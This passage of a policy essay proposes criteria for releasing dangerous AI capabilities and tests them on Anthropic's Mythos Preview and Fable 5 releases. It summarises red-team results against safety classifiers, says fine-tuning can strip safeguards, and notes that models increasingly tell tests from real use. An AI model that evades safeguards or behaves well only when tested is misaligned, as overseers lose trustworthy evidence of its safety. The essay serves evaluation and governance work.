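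The last column is deliberately hard to satisfy. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for calling a capability dangerous should be lower when the developer plans to publish the weights. Few people can retrain a frontier model, but one skilled team can strip out its safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Attackers can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has also defeated methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous information out of the training data lasts longer, but a user can still supply that information later.

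A developer can move through these steps with the same model. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered it more broadly and through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. That order is sensible. However, Z.AI helped write the framework that praises it, and the framework's account of the release mentions no test result that would have stopped the release.

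### Reviews, triggers, reasons and outside checks

Even with good criteria, a capability can stay withheld by default if nobody has to review it. The developer should schedule reviews, perhaps every 90 days, and publish which findings it can make, which it can't, and who is gathering the missing evidence. Naming that person matters as much as scheduling the reviews. Congress kept extending the fentanyl order partly because nobody could produce the evidence in time.

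The developer also needs a trigger for restricting access again. Clymer and colleagues propose that it keep testing after release, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit. One simple trigger would be a universal jailbreak that the developer hasn't blocked within seven days. Major changes should also prompt new tests. Tse and colleagues list changes to the training data, the model's tools and how the developer releases it. The developer can't recall open weights, so after a mistake it can only help people defend themselves.

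*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules already require companies to explain in a report on a model why they released it. The developer should publish its reasons and the result for each finding, including the tests the system failed. If the developer has to leave something out, an outsider should judge whether the omission was necessary. Anthropic has adopted a version of this by asking reviewers to comment on the redactions in its report on the risk of Mythos Preview acting against its users' interests.

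Finally, someone with no financial interest in the release should confirm each finding before access widens. Reviewers need to examine the final system. They also need a deadline, because reviews can be slow; the FDA took three years over xylazine. If they miss the deadline, the developer could admit some more vetted users while the review continues, but it should not publish the weights.

### Adding up scores or requiring every finding

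A developer could also combine the five findings into a single weighted sum, as Nutt's panel did with the harms of drugs. The invented example below compares that approach with a rule that requires a minimum score on every finding. Each capability gets 0 to 100 points per finding, and higher is always better. The developer releases a capability if its weighted sum is at least 60 under the first approach, or if it scores at least 50 on every finding under the second.

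| | Weight | Virus-design assistant | Code-repair assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little added harm | 0.3 | 10 | 60 |
| Safeguards hold | 0.1 | 70 | 60 |
| Defenders are ready | 0.1 | 60 | 55 |
| Somebody benefits | 0.4 | 100 | 55 |
| Misuse can be noticed and stopped | 0.1 | 80 | 60 |
| **Weighted total** | | **64** | **57.5** |
| Decision by weighted sum | | Release | Withhold |
| Decision by minimum findings | | Withhold | Release |

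The virus-design assistant scores 10 for added harm because it could help somebody start a pandemic. Its benefits to medicine are so large that it still qualifies for release under the weighted sum. The code-repair assistant has no serious weakness, but it does not qualify because it is only moderately useful.

Giving added harm more weight, as a supporter of scoring might propose, could make a total failure on that finding block release, but no set of weights can do this for all five findings. A capability that scores 0 on one finding and 100 on the others totals 100 × (1 − w), where w is the weight of the failed finding. With a pass mark of 60, it fails overall only if w is more than 0.4. The weights add up to 1, so at most two findings can have that much weight. On any of the others, a capability can score 0 and still pass if it scores 100 on the rest.

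Minimum findings also have a drawback. A capability that scored 49 for defenders' readiness and 100 for everything else would stay withheld, even though most people would want it released. Accepting a small shortfall for a large benefit is often reasonable when the harm is one victims can recover from, such as ordinary fraud. It is much harder to justify when the harm is a pandemic, because most of the people who died would neither have shared in the benefit nor had a say in the decision.

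A developer can combine the two rules by applying the minimums first and weighing benefits only for the capabilities that pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that works roughly this way. The company promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical level of risk and the company can't reduce that risk. Below that level, the company considers risks and benefits together.

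Tse and colleagues prefer one overall judgement to a separate test for each dimension. They point out that a model that is tolerable in a well-defended society can be intolerable in a badly defended one. This is a good reason to consider defences as well as the model's abilities when estimating added harm, but evaluators can do that and still refuse to let a large benefit cancel out the harm.

### A simple model of added harm

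A rough estimate of the harm a release adds each year is:

added harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success over existing tools × harm per success

The figures below are only illustrative. They assume that 1,000 criminals a year try to use a hosted model for some kind of attack and that 5% get past its safeguards. Their chance of success is 20% with the model and 10% with existing tools, so the model adds 10 percentage points. Each success costs the victims $2 million.

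| Case | Calculation | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $2 million | $10 million |
| Better safeguards let only 1% through | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × $2 million | $2 million |
| A rival's tool raises the existing chance to 18% | 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $2 million | $2 million |
| The developer publishes the weights | 1,000 × 1 × 0.10 × $2 million | $200 million |

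Better safeguards and a stronger rival both cut the added harm to $2 million, but the stronger rival also raises total harm. Before the rival's release, criminals using existing tools did 1,000 × 0.10 × $2 million, or $200 million, of damage a year. Afterwards they do $360 million. In the second case, the developer adds less harm only because the other tools available to criminals have become more dangerous, so the criteria need a limit on total risk as well as on added harm.

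Publishing the weights multiplies the harm by 20 because anyone can remove the safeguards. It also makes the harm last longer. If the developer shut down the hosted model after one month, the damage would stop at about $0.8 million, but the published weights would cause $1 billion of damage over five years if nothing else changed.

The share that gets past the safeguards is the crudest part of this model, because a patient attacker will usually get further than an impatient one. Clymer and colleagues instead measure safeguards by the time they add. If an attacker needs 100 hours with an unguarded model to reach a given chance of success, and 60 more to get around the safeguards, they reach that chance after 160 hours. Many people would give up before then. To find the added harm, Clymer and colleagues estimate how long attackers will keep trying, and subtract the risk without the AI system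 from the risk with it. They call their version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

Leaky safeguards can still protect against long projects. Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on the kind of classifier described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The paper considers an attacker who must complete every step of a project and who succeeds at each step 95% of the time with full help from the model. Based on the best tester's results, an attacker facing the safeguards gets full help 60% of the time. Otherwise the attacker gets half as much detail and succeeds 50% of the time. Each step then works 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%, of the time. Over ten steps, the chance of success falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰). For a one-step attack, it falls only from 95% to 77%. An attacker who can retry failed steps would do better.

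The inputs are often too uncertain to base a decision on the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks built from similar inputs. For one model, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. They differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

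Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the four inputs above could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from $0.12 million to $810 million, so the estimate can't show whether the harm is below a $50 million limit. For rare disasters, the range in dollars can be even wider. If experts put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the damage at $10 trillion, the expected harm is between $100 million and $10 billion a year.

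A developer should therefore make the finding only if even the highest plausible figure is below its limit. If the range crosses the limit, the developer has to gather more evidence, for instance by admitting a few more vetted users. The model is still useful for showing which input matters most and therefore what to test next.

### Trying the criteria on Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic was not bound by these criteria in 2026. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anthropic said at the time. The table shows which findings the public evidence would have supported for the access Anthropic gave.

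| Finding | Mythos Preview for vetted partners, April | Fable 5 for the public, June |
|---|---|---|
| Little added harm | Plausible, but no published estimate | Supported only if the safeguards hold |
| Safeguards hold | Partly; the protection came mainly from choosing the partners | Partly; a key outside test was unfinished |
| Defenders are ready | Not required, since they were the users | Not supported |
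| Somebody benefits | Supported | Supported for general work, from customers' reports |
| Misuse can be noticed and stopped | Withdrawal possible; little public evidence on detection | Withdrawal possible; no published detection rate |

A public release of Mythos Preview in April would clearly have failed these criteria, because Anthropic had no adequate safeguards and had only just begun to report the flaws. The limited release was much easier to justify. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

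In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also objected to having to trust Anthropic's data. Results Anthropic published in June suggest he had a point about finding flaws but not about exploiting them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos Preview crashed 77% of the programs in one internal test, compared with 62% for Opus 4.8, then the company's best public model. But Mythos Preview produced a working Firefox exploit in 71% of attempts, compared with only 9% for Opus 4.8. Most of the added risk therefore lay in writing exploits, the ability Anthropic still withheld from the public after it allowed flaw-finding in Fable 5.1.

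Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers sent such work to Opus 4.8. In one set of exploit tests, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic's conclusion depends almost entirely on how well the classifiers resist evasion, which these tests did not measure because nobody in them was trying to evade the classifiers.

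Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is close to a usable criterion, although it appeared only with the release. The results were mixed:

- Testers at the British AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.
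- Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw and needed five days to adapt it to the launch safeguards. It was mostly attacking Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.
- The public competition behind most of the 1,000 hours of testing that Anthropic cited also used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. It drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 attempts and produced none, but participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API.
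- Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards.

The safeguards were clearly a large improvement. Whether they met Anthropic's standard depends on what counts as holding up, which the company had not defined. The simplest course would have been to let the British testers finish testing.

Fable 5 most clearly failed the finding on defenders. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them, or 14%. Across all severities, they had repaired 97 of 1,596, according to the dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic thought it was probably missing some repairs and expected many more soon, but some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because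 they couldn't keep up.

Under the 90-day alternative, defenders' full 90 days to repair flaws reported by 7 April would have ended on 6 July, four weeks after Fable 5's release. Flaws reported later would have required a longer wait. A four-week delay is fairly minor for a company, and the government's suspension covered most of those weeks anyway. On the other hand, if Fable 5's safeguards worked, its release added little risk that the unrepaired flaws would be exploited. A developer could reasonably release with defenders less prepared if its safeguards were stronger, but it should specify that trade-off in advance.

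Anthropic had good examples of Fable 5's usefulness. The payments company Stripe reported that the model changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months. Anthropic's scientists also preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. But Fable 5's safeguards blocked most biology, so that result supports trusted access for biologists rather than the public release.

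Written criteria would also have made Anthropic's statements easier to follow. On 22 May it said that no company had strong enough safeguards. Six days later it reported "swift progress" and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, it said again that the safeguards didn't exist yet. All three statements may have been true at the time, but Anthropic published no test result that showed what had changed.

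### Objections to explicit criteria

A developer that knows the test can train its model to pass only that test. To make this harder, outside testers can keep the questions secret and change them for each release, while the developer still publishes the pass mark. Clymer and colleagues would also forbid the developer to train its safeguards on the testers' attacks, except as part of ordinary repairs. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Tse and colleagues note, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary users even when the questions are secret.

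Criteria also go out of date, as Anthropic's browser test did once its newest models scored perfectly. Specifying the attackers' skill and time is safer than naming a particular test, because new attackers bring new methods. The criteria will still need revision. If the developer revises them while a release is pending, it should publish the results under both versions so that outsiders can see whether the change altered the decision.

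Publishing criteria and results could also help attackers. They would learn a lot from a description of a working jailbreak, though very little from a pass mark of 5%. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in April by publishing cryptographic hashes for unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but the owner can use it later to prove that the document hasn't changed. A developer could publish hashes of its sensitive test results on the day of release, and the results themselves after fixing the problems.

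Weeks of expert testing might ruin a small company, though a large one could easily afford it. But the criteria would apply only to capabilities dangerous enough to withhold, and few small companies have any. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for open-weight models well below the frontier. Governments could pay for testing, since they already do some of it. A small company with a dangerous model would still face the full tests, which is fair to the people the model might harm, because the company's size doesn't reduce the harm.

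Release criteria should leave room for experienced judgement, which many people inside these companies would say works better than any list. No list anticipates everything, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether formal safety arguments suit a technology that changes so fast. Cautious rules can also raise so many false alarms that people stop taking them seriously. But judgement should only be able to add to the criteria, not override them. Staff could withhold a capability that passed every test if something about it worried them, but they couldn't give the public one that had failed. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks has a similar rule, which lets scorers raise a severity rating but never lower it. In an emergency, such as a new epidemic, the developer could still give the capability to a few vetted researchers.

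Withholding a capability is useful if defenders use the delay to repair flaws, even when only one developer does it. The hardest objection to answer is that this restraint is futile. If rivals have similar models within 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic expected in June, one company's criteria can't keep the capability away from criminals for long. But serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to repair, so maintainers with enough staff could make a great many repairs in six months.

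The criteria also account for rivals without the special clauses in company frameworks. When a rival releases a similar tool, the developer's own release adds less harm, so the finding on added harm becomes easier to make. The developer would still have to show that its safeguards work and that total risk is below the limit. But if a rival's open weights have already pushed total risk over the limit, that requirement would keep a well-guarded model from the public while criminals used the rival's. In that case, the developer should be able to release its model if it can show that doing so would help defenders more than attackers, and if an outsider checks that claim before the release.
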